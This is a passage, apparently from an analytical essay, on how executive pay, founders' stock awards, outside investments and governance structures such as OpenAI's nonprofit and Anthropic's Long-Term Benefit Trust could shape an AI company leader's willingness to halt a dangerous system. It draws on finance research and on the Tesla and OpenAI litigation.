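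Recalls were more common when options made up more of executives' pay. *Stock options* (Chandler, 2016) quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. If this is a relative increase, a 10% chance of a recall would rise to 13.5%. *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015) reports that the recalls included products that could cause serious injury or death and others with temporary or reversible effects.

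This is a correlation. The researchers measured pay before the recalls, so the recalls did not cause the option grants, but a third factor could explain both. For example, a young medical-device company might pay its chief executive mostly in options and also launch many new products, some of which go wrong.

Recalls are also an awkward measure of caution, because a company that recalls a product has made a mistake but has also withdrawn something unsafe at a cost to itself, which is close to what a halt would require. The number of recalls would understate how many unsafe products a company sold if executives with many options were slow to admit faults, and overstate the problem if they were unusually quick to recall products. The study supports the view that option pay leads to more safety problems, but it cannot show whether the same executives resist fixing them.

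Chandler reports that options had no apparent effect on chief executives who had been in the job for ten years or more, and Adam Wowak described founders as "more or less immune". The researchers did not test restricted stock, which Wowak thought might balance gains and losses better than options.

Some evidence on ordinary shares comes from *Swinging for the fences*, which predates the Stanford study of the same name. Sanders and Hambrick (2007) found that chief executives with many options invested heavily and produced extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. According to BYU News, results were less lopsided for chief executives with large shareholdings. This fits the theory, but a big loss for shareholders is different from an accident that hurts the public.

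### The dispute over the banks

If owning shares makes leaders careful, the banks whose chief executives owned the most should have done best in the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this on 95 large American banks and other lenders. They calculated how much each chief executive stood to gain, at the end of 2006, from a 1% rise in the share price, and then looked at the banks' returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

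On this measure, banks whose chief executives had one standard deviation more at stake had returns 9.6 percentage points lower. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars, they found no significant link with returns. Banks that paid their chief executives with more options did not do worse either, which is evidence against the simple view that options cause disasters.

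The average bank chief executive in the study lost $31.5 million on shares during the credit crisis, and the median lost $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders. Stulz stated the conclusion in the title of a World Bank post, *CEO pay at banks is not to blame for the credit crisis*. But the study compares different banks in a single crisis, so it cannot show what the same leaders would have done with different pay.

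Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected to counting only the losses in 2008. They added up the money, in 2009 dollars, that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed that year, had already taken out.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $88 million | $62 million |
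| Chief executive's net proceeds from selling shares, 2000–2008 | $289 million | $461 million |
| Chief executive's paper loss from the 2007 peak | over $900 million | $931 million |
| Top five executives' bonuses and share sales, 2000–2008 | $1.4 billion | $1 billion |
| Value of the top five's holdings in 2000 | $800 million | $600 million |

The executive teams at both banks made large net gains over the whole period, while shareholders who kept their stock from 2000 lost most of their money. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses. Both banks made executives wait five years before selling stock awards, but the executives still sold shares every year.

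Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not expect the collapse, because they would otherwise have sold everything. They argue that an executive who can cash in after each good year has a reason to raise this year's results, even if doing so risks ruin later. They do not claim to have shown that this incentive changed any decision. They studied only two banks, both famous for failing, so they could not compare these executives with cautious ones who had similar pay.

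*Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2014) extended the work to 14 of the largest American financial institutions and found that pay incentives were correlated with excessive risk-taking. The chief executives were 30 times more likely to sell their banks' shares than to buy them, and their earnings exceeded their 2008 share losses by $649 million, according to *Another CEO scandal* in Maclean's. The selling is weaker evidence than it sounds, because executives paid in shares will naturally sell more than they buy, even if they are confident, to spend some of the money or invest it elsewhere.

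Both sides may be partly right. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú, in *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis*, found that among heavily indebted financial companies, those whose chief executives gained more from a rising share price were more likely to fail. At such companies, as in Bebchuk and Spamann's bank example, lenders bear most of a large loss, so shares behave like options. The bankers could have served their shareholders faithfully, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz think, and still had a bad incentive. This would also explain why banks whose leaders had more options did no worse, since ordinary shares could already encourage the same gambles.

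The cashing out by executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman is less relevant to Musk's 2025 award, because he cannot sell a tranche until five years after he earns it. It matters more for leaders who can sell shares now and would keep the money if a disaster came later.

### How far this applies to a halt

The studies suggest that pay affects how executives make decisions. The evidence is strongest for the effect of stock options on ordinary business risk. It is mixed for plain shares, which make up most of what the richest AI leaders own. Large holdings seem to encourage caution in some companies but don't seem to have made the banks safer.

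A halt is also an unusual decision, and a leader might face a serious choice about it only once. Executives decide how much to borrow every year, so Shue and Townsend could average thousands of such decisions to find an effect of a few percent. Directors, employees, regulators and journalists would be watching a leader's choice about halting, and fear of blame might outweigh the money. But the money could be far greater than in any of these studies. The average bank executive lost $31.5 million, less than 1% of what Musk's first tranche could pay.

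Pay probably has a more predictable effect on the smaller decisions that come before a halt, such as how long to test a model or whether to delay a release for another check. These decisions are frequent and mostly private, like those behind a faulty drug or medical device. An executive who cuts a week of testing does not have to tell anyone that she chose money over safety, and may not see it that way herself.

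Borrowing could also make a later halt harder. If option-like pay encourages AI executives to take on debt, as it did in Shue and Townsend's sample, their companies will have more interest to pay while a system is switched off. An executive could borrow heavily for new data centres before anyone considers a halt, then find two years later that the company cannot afford one.

The effect should also differ between people at the same company. Shue and Townsend found that new options increased volatility more when they were large relative to the options an executive already held. Meta's 2026 options were the first it had granted to senior executives since going public. If the pattern holds there, the options could have an unusually strong effect on the people advising Zuckerberg about a halt.

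## Whether pay moves founders who are already billionaires

Studies of ordinary executives are a poor guide to someone as rich as Musk. He could spend a million dollars a day for 2,400 years before using up his $890 billion, even if it earned nothing. The first tranche of his 2025 award, worth about $6.1 billion at the market value Tesla must reach for him to earn it, would increase his wealth by less than 1%.

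People who think more pay cannot matter to a billionaire founder usually argue that he can already buy anything he wants and that the shares he owns already make him richer whenever the company grows.

The first reason is weaker than it looks if each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, as economists often assume. On that assumption, $6.1 billion matters as much to Musk as $343 does to someone with $50,000. But all twelve tranches, worth $770 billion, would matter as much to him as $43,000 does to that person, and losing 30% of his wealth would hurt him as much as losing $15,000 would hurt them. The assumption probably overstates how much money matters to the very rich, because they run out of things to buy.

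The two reasons also conflict. If another $10 billion is worthless to a founder, gaining $10 billion on his existing shares cannot motivate him either. His stake is an incentive only if he wants money for something other than personal spending. The lawsuit over Musk's 2018 award, *Tornetta v. Musk*, produced unusually detailed evidence about what else a founder might want money for.

### The 2018 award

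In January 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk options in twelve tranches, each for 1% of the company's shares at the time. To earn a tranche, he had to raise Tesla's market value by $50 billion and reach a target for revenue or adjusted EBITDA over four consecutive quarters. Tesla was then worth a little over $50 billion, and the last tranche required $650 billion. Tesla told shareholders the award could be worth up to $55.8 billion. It estimated the award's accounting value at $2.6 billion and later reported $2.3 billion.

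Shareholders approved the award in March 2018. Excluding Musk and his brother Kimbal, 73% of the votes cast were in favour, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court Applies Traditional Entire Fairness Standard to Large Equity Award* (2024). Tornetta, a Tesla shareholder, sued that June. By early 2023, Tesla had met all the milestones and the options had fully vested, but the case was still undecided (Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* (2025)).

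### The "$55.8 billion question"

Delaware courts normally leave executive pay to the board, but in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al* (2024) the trial judge, Kathaleen McCormick, did not defer to Tesla's board, because she found that Musk had in effect controlled the decision on his own pay. He owned only 21.9% of Tesla, but he was its star chief executive and had close ties to the people who were supposed to bargain with him. One director on the pay committee regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. Tesla's general counsel, who carried proposals between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

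The directors therefore had to prove that the award was fair. They could not rely on the shareholder vote, because Tesla had told shareholders that key directors were independent when they were not.

Their lawyers described the deal as "6% for $600 billion", meaning that Musk's stake would rise by about six percentage points, and only if he made Tesla $600 billion more valuable. McCormick replied that Musk already stood to gain over $10 billion from every $50 billion of growth. If Tesla grew by the full $600 billion, his 21.9% stake would gain about $131 billion before dilution, so the award raised his possible gain by roughly 42%.

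McCormick wrote that the "$55.8 billion question" was whether Tesla needed the award at all. A pay consultant had put nearly the same question on a slide for a committee meeting in August 2017, but she found no evidence that any director had discussed it. She also doubted that the early targets required extraordinary effort, since Tesla had judged some of them 70% likely to be met soon after the grant.

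Professor Charles Elson argued, in a brief that McCormick found persuasive, that companies adopted stock pay for professional managers who owned few shares. A founder who owns a fifth of the company already has the incentive that such pay is meant to create. Microsoft said in 2006 that Bill Gates received no stock pay because he already owned so much of the company, and Facebook gave the same reason in 2019 for not granting Zuckerberg more shares.

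McCormick cancelled the whole award in January 2024 because the directors had failed to prove that it was fair. She did not rule that a large shareholder can never deserve more shares.

If she was right about the stake, Musk would have had a strong financial reason to avoid a costly halt even without the award. Her reasoning therefore supports the worry that leaders' wealth makes them less willing to halt, but weakens the case against stock awards in particular.

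### Why the Supreme Court restored the award

In June 2024 Tesla held a second vote with McCormick's opinion attached, and shareholders approved the award again. She refused to change her decision. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed it in December 2025 on a narrow ground, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2025) explains. Cancelling a contract is supposed to put both sides back where they started, but no court could give Musk back six years of work. He had done what the award required and Tesla had benefited, and cancellation would have left him unpaid. The court awarded Tornetta $1 in damages.

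Tornetta argued that the rise in value of the shares Musk already owned was adequate pay. The court rejected this argument because Musk had those shares before Tesla promised him the award, so they could not be payment for work he did afterwards.

Whether he is owed the award is a different question from whether he needed it. Suppose a residents' association promises a homeowner $1,000 to repaint her house, and the new paint adds $20,000 to its value. She might well have painted it anyway, which would have made the offer unnecessary, but the association still owes her the $1,000 once she has done the work.

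The Supreme Court did not decide whether Musk's existing stake was enough to motivate him. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*, by Bell, Kristy and Grasso, reports that the court called the stake a "powerful incentive". But the court did not review McCormick's finding that the award was unfair, which rested partly on the view that the stake may have been motivation enough.

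Lawyers disagree about how much of her ruling survives. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, one of the firms that represented Tornetta, says in *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement in Response to Ruling* (2025) that the Supreme Court affirmed that Tesla's directors had breached their duties. Simpson Thacher, which filed a brief on the winning side, says the court did not decide whether they had. The justices wrote that they had "varying views" on the matter, which fits Simpson Thacher's account better. However, courts usually award nominal damages only to someone who has been wronged.

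### Would Musk have left?

Tesla's directors argued at trial that without the award Musk might have spent more time at SpaceX and kept his Tesla shares as a passive investment. This is a good objection to McCormick's view, because Musk's stake gave him a reason to want Tesla to succeed, but he could have hoped somebody else would do the work.

McCormick answered that a board worried about Musk's time could have asked him to commit some of it to Tesla. The subject was on the agenda for a call with him in September 2017, but nobody raised it, and Musk later said doing so "would be silly". The award even allowed him to step down as chief executive and become chief product officer. Musk had also said he meant to stay at Tesla for life, with or without the award.

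Jeff Bezos is a useful comparison. He ran Amazon until 2021 without ever receiving a stock award, although he too owned a rocket company.

Musk's position had changed by January 2024, two weeks before McCormick's ruling, when he wrote that he would rather build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. He had already founded xAI, where he could build them. Denholm's warning before the 2025 vote that Tesla might lose him therefore had some basis.

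Musk's threat was not strong evidence either, because he was bargaining when he made it, and the directors who repeated it had their own reasons to keep him happy. Denholm had made $280 million by selling some of the options Tesla gave her as a director, a sum she called "life-changing". Besides, Musk was demanding votes, which a cash bonus of the same value would not have given him.

Tesla's value rose after 2018 to more than $1 trillion by the end of 2021. Musk had both his old stake and the new award throughout, so nobody can tell from the share price which of them motivated him, or whether either did.

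### Pay as recognition

*CEO compensation* (Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, 2023) surveyed directors and investors and concluded that pay matters because chief executives want to be treated fairly, not because they want to consume more. Respondents thought that reputation and an executive's own interest in the work were stronger motives than incentive pay. The desire for fairness could explain why a board might reward good results even when a chief executive's shares already give him enough reason to pursue them.

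Edmans and colleagues surveyed more than 200 directors of companies in the FTSE All-Share, a broad index of British shares, and more than 150 investors in British companies. They were therefore asking the people who set and approve pay, rather than chief executives themselves, what moves chief executives. Few of the executives these respondents had in mind can have been billionaires, and directors may prefer to describe large awards as fair treatment.

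But people may not care less about fairness as they get richer. A founder who has worked towards a target for six years could feel cheated if a halt cost him the reward a month before he earned it, even if he would never have spent the money. He might resent losing the reward more than an equal loss on his existing shares, because nobody had promised him that their price would rise.

Musk does not seem to have sought as much as he could get in 2017. When Tesla's general counsel sent him figures showing that his latest proposal would give him options on 29 million shares, Musk replied that this was more than he had intended and asked for 20.9 million. He later described this as "negotiating against myself". He still received the largest award that any public company had ever granted, so he evidently had some reason to want it.

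### Consumption, rank, projects and control

A billionaire might want a stock award to buy things, gain status, fund projects outside the company, or control the company.

Consumption is the easiest motive to dismiss, because no plausible halt would force Musk, Zuckerberg or Huang to live differently. After a 30% fall in his wealth, Musk would still have $623 billion, and McCormick noted that Musk owned only one home.

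Rank matters more than money to founders who are already billionaires. Antonio Gracias, a Tesla director and close friend of Musk's, testified that the board wanted milestones that would give Musk the "dopamine hits" he needed. A certified milestone is a public sign of success, and a halt would delay or prevent it. A founder who wants to be ahead of his rivals would be hurt much more by halting alone than by halting with them, because nobody overtakes him in a joint halt.

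A founder can have more money than he could spend on himself and still want more for large projects. In July 2017 Musk told Tesla's general counsel that he wanted the extra pay to put as much as possible towards "minimizing existential risk" by settling Mars. McCormick accepted that he was sincere, though she questioned whether even this award would cover a meaningful share of the cost, which Musk had put in the trillions. A founder with a goal that expensive could want his next $10 billion nearly as much as his first. The same may be true of Anthropic's founders, if they give away as much as they have promised.

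One of the dangers Musk hopes to escape by colonizing Mars is AI itself, which he fears could wipe out humanity or reduce people to "the equivalent of a house cat". He could therefore refuse to halt a dangerous system because he believed the money he kept would fund a refuge from it. If he thought that halting would reduce the chance of human extinction by two percentage points, and that spending the $267 billion he would lose in a 30% fall on Mars would reduce it by one, he should still halt. But both numbers would be guesses, and he might overestimate the benefit of Mars because he has been working on the project since 2002.

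Unlike the other three, control is not lost when the share price falls. If Tesla's shares fell 30%, Musk would have the same number of votes, unless he had to sell shares to repay a loan. But if a halt made him miss a tranche, he would never get the votes attached to its 35.3 million shares. He could buy the same number of shares for about $13.6 billion at the October 2026 price, but he would have to borrow the money or sell part of another company.

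| What the founder wants | Cost of a lower share price | Cost of a missed tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Things to buy | almost none | almost none |
| Rank | some, less if rivals fall too | loss of a public success |
| Money for projects | large | large, if he expected to earn it |
| Control | none, unless he has to sell shares | loss of the extra votes |

A halt would therefore mainly hurt founders who want money for large projects or more control, and to a lesser extent those who care about rank. If Musk wants money for projects, his existing shares matter much more than the 2025 award, which adds only about 6% to 25% to what he would lose in a halt. If he mainly wants control, the award could account for nearly everything he would lose.

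### The dilemma about founders

If pay does not affect what a founder does, a stock award cannot discourage him from halting, keep him at the company or make him work harder. Shareholders would then get nothing for the billions they give him, and a bonus for safety would have no effect either. If pay does affect him, the board has a reason to make the award, but a large reward for delivering robots may also make him slower to suspend them.

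If Tesla's board claims that the award will keep Musk working on robots, it would need to explain why the award would have no effect on his willingness to stop making them. Critics who call the award both pointless and dangerous would also need to explain how it can be both.

Both sides can defend their positions, but only with more specific claims. The board could say that pay affects where Musk spends his time but not what he would do in an emergency. He runs several companies he cares about, so a fairly weak incentive might draw him to Tesla, while his fear of AI and of public blame might decide whether he halts. Critics could say that his existing stake was enough to keep him at Tesla, and that the award matters only at particular moments, such as when a halt would cost him a tranche he was about to earn.

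The evidence fits the critics' account slightly better. Musk said before the 2018 award that he would stay regardless, and his later threat to build AI elsewhere was about voting power. But nobody has observed him choosing between earning a tranche of stock and halting AI work, and his conduct in 2017 suggests that he cares about more than the size of his award.

A cash bonus for safety would probably do little to persuade a founder like Musk to agree to a halt. Money for his Mars plans or extra shareholder votes might work better, but rewarding him with votes for one halt would make it harder for anyone to overrule him if he refused the next.

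## Chief executives without equity

If owning shares makes leaders less willing to halt AI development, a leader who owns none should be easier to trust with that decision. The usual example is Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, one of the most valuable AI companies, but has no direct stake in it.

The earlier model of two leaders seems to support this. A leader with no stake loses nothing by halting, so any concern for other people is enough to make her stop. But the model assumes that she owns nothing else that would fall in value, that she wants nothing else from the company's growth, and that the company will obey her. Altman's case gives reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

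### From the Senate to the witness stand

When Altman testified about AI before a Senate committee in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. According to AIChief, Altman replied that he was "paid enough for health insurance" and had no equity in OpenAI, and Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer.

Altman did not mention his indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed it under oath three years later. Altman calls the interest a "tiny, tiny sliver", so it probably has little effect on his decisions. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the omission to challenge Altman's truthfulness, according to The Mendocino Voice.

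OpenAI gave Altman no shares when it restructured in October 2025 (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman to Receive No Stake in OpenAI’s New Structure*, 2025), although the restructuring was an obvious opportunity to do so. The nonprofit that controls the company got 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and employees the remaining 47% (*OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization*).

Molo questioned Altman in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. OpenAI*. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its biggest early donor, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman within two hours. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that their lawyers had argued that Musk supported the change and sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. The trial made many of Altman's investments public, but the verdict does not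 settle whether his investments have influenced his decisions at OpenAI.

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing AI safety and alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). In an interview reported a month later, he said he still had no direct equity and regretted it (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). In the same interview, he promised that OpenAI would put its mission first after listing, even if the share price fell "a lot".

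Delaying the listing is some evidence that he means it, since a listing would help OpenAI's investors and staff sell their shares. But Altman himself gave up little by delaying. According to *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026), a listing would also bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's deals with companies he has invested in, so he may have had a personal reason to wait.

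### Exposure through other companies

Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives end-of-2025 values for the main ones.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | fusion power | about $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement on buying power in future |
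| Stripe | payments | $633 million | commercial deal |
| Retro Biosciences | anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | commercial deal |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit | online forum | sold by the end of 2025 | 2024 content deal |

The other four were the staff management software maker Lattice, the AI device maker Humane, the AI software maker Software Applications, and the AI drug company Formation Bio. Altman has also invested in the rocket maker Stoke Space, which he approached in 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space, according to GeekWire. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article very hostile to Altman, cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than 80 companies in his portfolio, at least ten of which had deals with OpenAI or were discussing them.

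The size of a company's deal with OpenAI is a poor guide to how much Altman could gain from it. Cerebras had a $10 billion contract with OpenAI, but his stake in the company was worth only $3.2 million. Even if the stake has risen more than sixfold since, as 新智元 reports, it is a small part of his fortune. Helion has never sold OpenAI any power, yet it is by far his largest disclosed holding. He invested $375 million in Helion in 2021 and owns roughly a third of it. Fortune (2024) reports that he told MIT Technology Review he had put all his "liquid net worth" into Helion and Retro.

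In June 2026 investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion, nearly triple its value in January 2025. Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*, links the funding to demand for electricity from AI data centres. 新智元 puts Altman's stake after that round at $4.1 billion or more. A 30% fall in Helion's value would cost him at least $1.2 billion. Amodei would lose about five times as much from the same fall in Anthropic's shares, before counting his promise to charity.

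A halt might not cause such a fall, though. If only OpenAI stopped, other AI companies would still need electricity. Helion plans to supply its first customer, Microsoft, from 2028, and also has a deal with the steelmaker Nucor. A few months without training new models would hardly matter to Helion, which has no revenue and is still trying to make fusion work commercially. Altman's holdings give him more reason to fear a long halt across the industry, which could make investors doubt that data centres will need so much power. Stripe and Retro have less to do with the growth of AI, so counting all his stakes in OpenAI's business partners would overstate his exposure to a halt.

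### What recusal leaves out

OpenAI usually handles these conflicts by having Altman recuse himself. Altman told the court that he was "recused from it on both sides" when Helion and OpenAI made their 2024 agreement. He defined recusal as staying out of "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

That still left him able to do a lot. He had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to look into working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. He also spends "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing power for OpenAI, and until March 2026 he did so while chairing Helion's board. He took part in the Reddit negotiations because OpenAI's board thought he knew the background best, but the board approved the final terms. His Reddit holdings had been worth more than $600 million when the company went public two months earlier.

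In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cites reporting that he suggested OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. That valuation would have made his Helion stake worth over $10 billion on paper, about six times its value at the end of 2025. Some OpenAI employees were so uneasy that they avoided the online channel where colleagues were discussing the proposal. The investment did not go ahead, which 新智元 attributes to protests inside the company.

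Recusal would help even less with a decision to halt. Altman can leave the room while others discuss a power contract, but a chief executive would normally lead the decision to stop training a model. If he stepped aside from every decision that affected demand for electricity or chips, he could hardly run OpenAI.

### Power, a place in history and a later grant

Altman says that he used to be very motivated by money but no longer wants more "stuff". There is some evidence for this, as he testified that he gave early employees equity interests he owned, worth several times the $3.75 million he donated to OpenAI. When his interviewer asked in September 2026 whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and that he wanted to do the most impactful job in the world and leave a mark.

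A halt could threaten these ambitions as much as it threatens a shareholder's wealth. If OpenAI stopped and Google carried on, Altman might soon be running a company that no longer mattered much. But he might also be remembered more for halting a dangerous system than for releasing another model, so the wish to be important does not always favour carrying on. Owning shares has a more predictable effect, because shareholders nearly always lose money when a halt hurts the company.

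Attachment to the company could also make stopping harder. Altman told the court that when he was dismissed in 2023, he had poured years of his life into OpenAI and "was watching it about to be destroyed" (Quartz (2026)). He would have felt much the same whether or not he owned shares.

He may still receive equity. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, so a 1% grant would have been worth $5 billion. Forbes estimated his whole fortune at $4 billion in May 2026. If, to use invented odds, he thought he had a one in five chance of such a grant and that ordering a halt would end it, the halt would cost him $1 billion on average. The effect would also depend on the type of grant. With stock options, he would want the share price to be low on the day of the grant, so a temporary halt just before that day could make him richer.

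### The staff have shares too

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. Former directors testified at the trial about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. The House Oversight Committee cites a report that the board also worried about how little it knew of his investments. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

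The employees had money at stake because they expected to sell some of their shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The deal would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put it in doubt. But they also had other reasons to protest. Many liked Altman, and the board had barely explained itself. Anyone who left for Microsoft would have risked giving up OpenAI shares, although threatening to leave was a good way to protect those shares if the board gave in. Since almost everyone signed the letter, we can't tell from the signatures how many people signed for the money.

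The episode is only indirect evidence about a halt, because the board was replacing the chief executive, not halting an AI system. It does show that other people's shares can matter even when the chief executive has none. If Altman ordered a long halt, employees could leave for a rival that was still training models, and they might have more reason to leave than in 2023. A 30% fall from the October 2025 valuation would cost employees and investors other than Microsoft and the nonprofit about $70 billion.

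The people closest to him would bear some of that loss. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion, so he would lose about $9 billion, more than Amodei would lose at Anthropic. In private notes from 2017, which Musk's lawyers used as evidence, Brockman asked himself: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). He also owns part of Altman's family fund and stakes in two start-ups that Altman has backed.

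### Giving the last word to people with no stake

Another approach is to let leaders own shares but give people who own none the power to overrule them. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, only partly fits. Its directors do not personally own the Foundation's shares, but the Foundation itself had interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Board chair Bret Taylor explains in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that it will also receive more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone. The Foundation, which has the power to overrule Altman, therefore has a market-value target similar to those in executives' awards. A 30% fall in the value of the shares it already owns would erase $42 billion, about a thousand times what it gave in grants in 2025. Directors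 who hoped to spend that money on good causes might find a halt painful even though they own none of it.

According to Anthropic, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust own no equity in the company, take no share of its profits, and are paid only for their time and service. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

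The Trust holds Class T shares, which pay nothing but let it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) states that this majority was four of the seven board seats before the November listing. If Amodei refused to withdraw a dangerous model, the trustees could replace directors who backed him, and the new majority could order the withdrawal or dismiss him. None of the trustees would lose money on Anthropic shares by doing this.

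But shareholders still have some power. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If both groups opposed a halt, the employees might not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did. The trust agreement is not public, so it is hard for outsiders to check how easily the trustees could act.

The trustees' independence is also more limited than it might seem. The directors they choose may own shares, and two other directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, own billions of dollars' worth. A trustee who owned no Anthropic equity but had a large holding in Nvidia could still lose a lot of money in an industry-wide halt. Altman's investments raise the same problem. There is no sign that any trustee has such a holding.

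A trustee who has no stake may also lack the knowledge to recognize a dangerous AI system. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trustees' combined experience as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Even impartial trustees could accept management's assurance that a model was safe if they did not know enough to challenge it.

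### An owner's reasons for care

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried objects to giving people without a stake this much power. His example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept control over its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in protest. Fried told Fortune that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", however much it hurt Unilever, and were hard to remove.

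That danger also applies to a halt. In the model, a leader with no stake would impose a $300 billion loss on a company's shareholders to remove a one in 10,000 chance of $16 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of only $1.6 billion. She bears none of the loss, so she has no financial reason to check whether a cheaper precaution would be enough. The Ben & Jerry's case is less worrying for shareholders than Fried suggests, however, because Unilever got around the decision in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream.

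A leader without shares might just as easily be too careless. In the model, if she cares only about herself, she loses nothing from either a halt or a disaster, so a small bonus or a wish to please investors could determine her decision. She could also leave before the damage appeared, whereas an owner who cannot sell her shares for years would still lose money if a system she approved failed after she left.

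A chief executive without equity lacks one motive to prevent accidents, the fear of losing money on her shares. This matters most when the company could afford to pay for the accident, because shares do little to make a leader fear a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for.

A chief executive who owns none of the company can also gain more by favoring his outside investments at its expense. Suppose OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million for electricity. A chief executive who owned 30% of Helion and none of OpenAI would gain about $30 million. If he also owned 10% of OpenAI, he would lose $10 million there and gain only $20 million overall. Giving Altman OpenAI shares would therefore reduce this conflict, but it would also make a halt cost him more. He left Helion's board in March 2026 but kept his Helion shares, so the conflict remained. Selling them would remove it without increasing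 what a halt would cost him.

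## Leaders with stakes in rival AI ventures

Altman's outside holdings are mainly in companies that do business with OpenAI. A leader can also own part of a rival AI developer, which may gain some of the customers who leave during a halt. That would reduce the leader's losses from the halt but not the halted company's.

### One leader, two companies

Suppose a leader owns 20% of company A and 40% of company B, and both sell AI models. If A halts, its value falls by $100 billion. Some of its customers move to B, whose value rises by $30 billion. The leader loses $20 billion on her A shares and gains $12 billion on her B shares, a net loss of $8 billion.

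By halting A, she would break even if B captured $50 billion and make $8 billion if B captured $70 billion. The table also shows how other halts would change her wealth, in billions of dollars. As in the earlier model, it assumes that a company loses less in an industry-wide halt than by halting alone.

| Who halts | Change in A's value | Change in B's value | Leader's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
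| A alone, B captures a little | −100 | +30 | −8 |
| A alone, B captures a lot | −100 | +70 | +8 |
| B alone | +30 | −100 | −34 |
| A and B, while other rivals carry on | −100 | −100 | −60 |
| Every developer | −40 | −40 | −24 |

Owning shares in B as well as A reverses her preference between A halting alone and the whole industry halting. With shares only in A, she would lose $20 billion if A halted alone and $8 billion if the whole industry halted, so she would prefer the industry-wide halt. With shares in both companies, she would lose $8 billion if A halted alone and $24 billion if the whole industry halted.

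The halt that costs her the least money may also do the least good. If B has a similar system and takes over A's customers, the danger has mostly moved from A to B. If B also hires A's engineers and finishes the same model, the danger may not have fallen at all. But if the fault is peculiar to A's system, a halt at A is what the public needs, and her stake in B makes it easier for her to order one.

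A milestone award at A would counteract this. If halting also cost her $9.5 billion in expected award value, as in the earlier model, her net loss would rise from $8 billion to $17.5 billion. B would have to capture about $74 billion for her to break even.

A's other shareholders would have good reason to be suspicious. They own 80% of A, so they would lose $80 billion, and those with no shares in B would get nothing back. They might suspect her of inventing the danger even if it was real, and an honest leader might put off a necessary halt to avoid that accusation. She could answer the accusation by making B observe the same restrictions, but that would cost her far more than $8 billion. She could answer it more cheaply by letting directors with no stake in B make the decision.

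If she controls both companies, she can stop them on the same day, whereas neither of two separate owners could be sure that the other would stop. This advantage would help most if A and B were well ahead of everyone else.

### Do common owners compete less?

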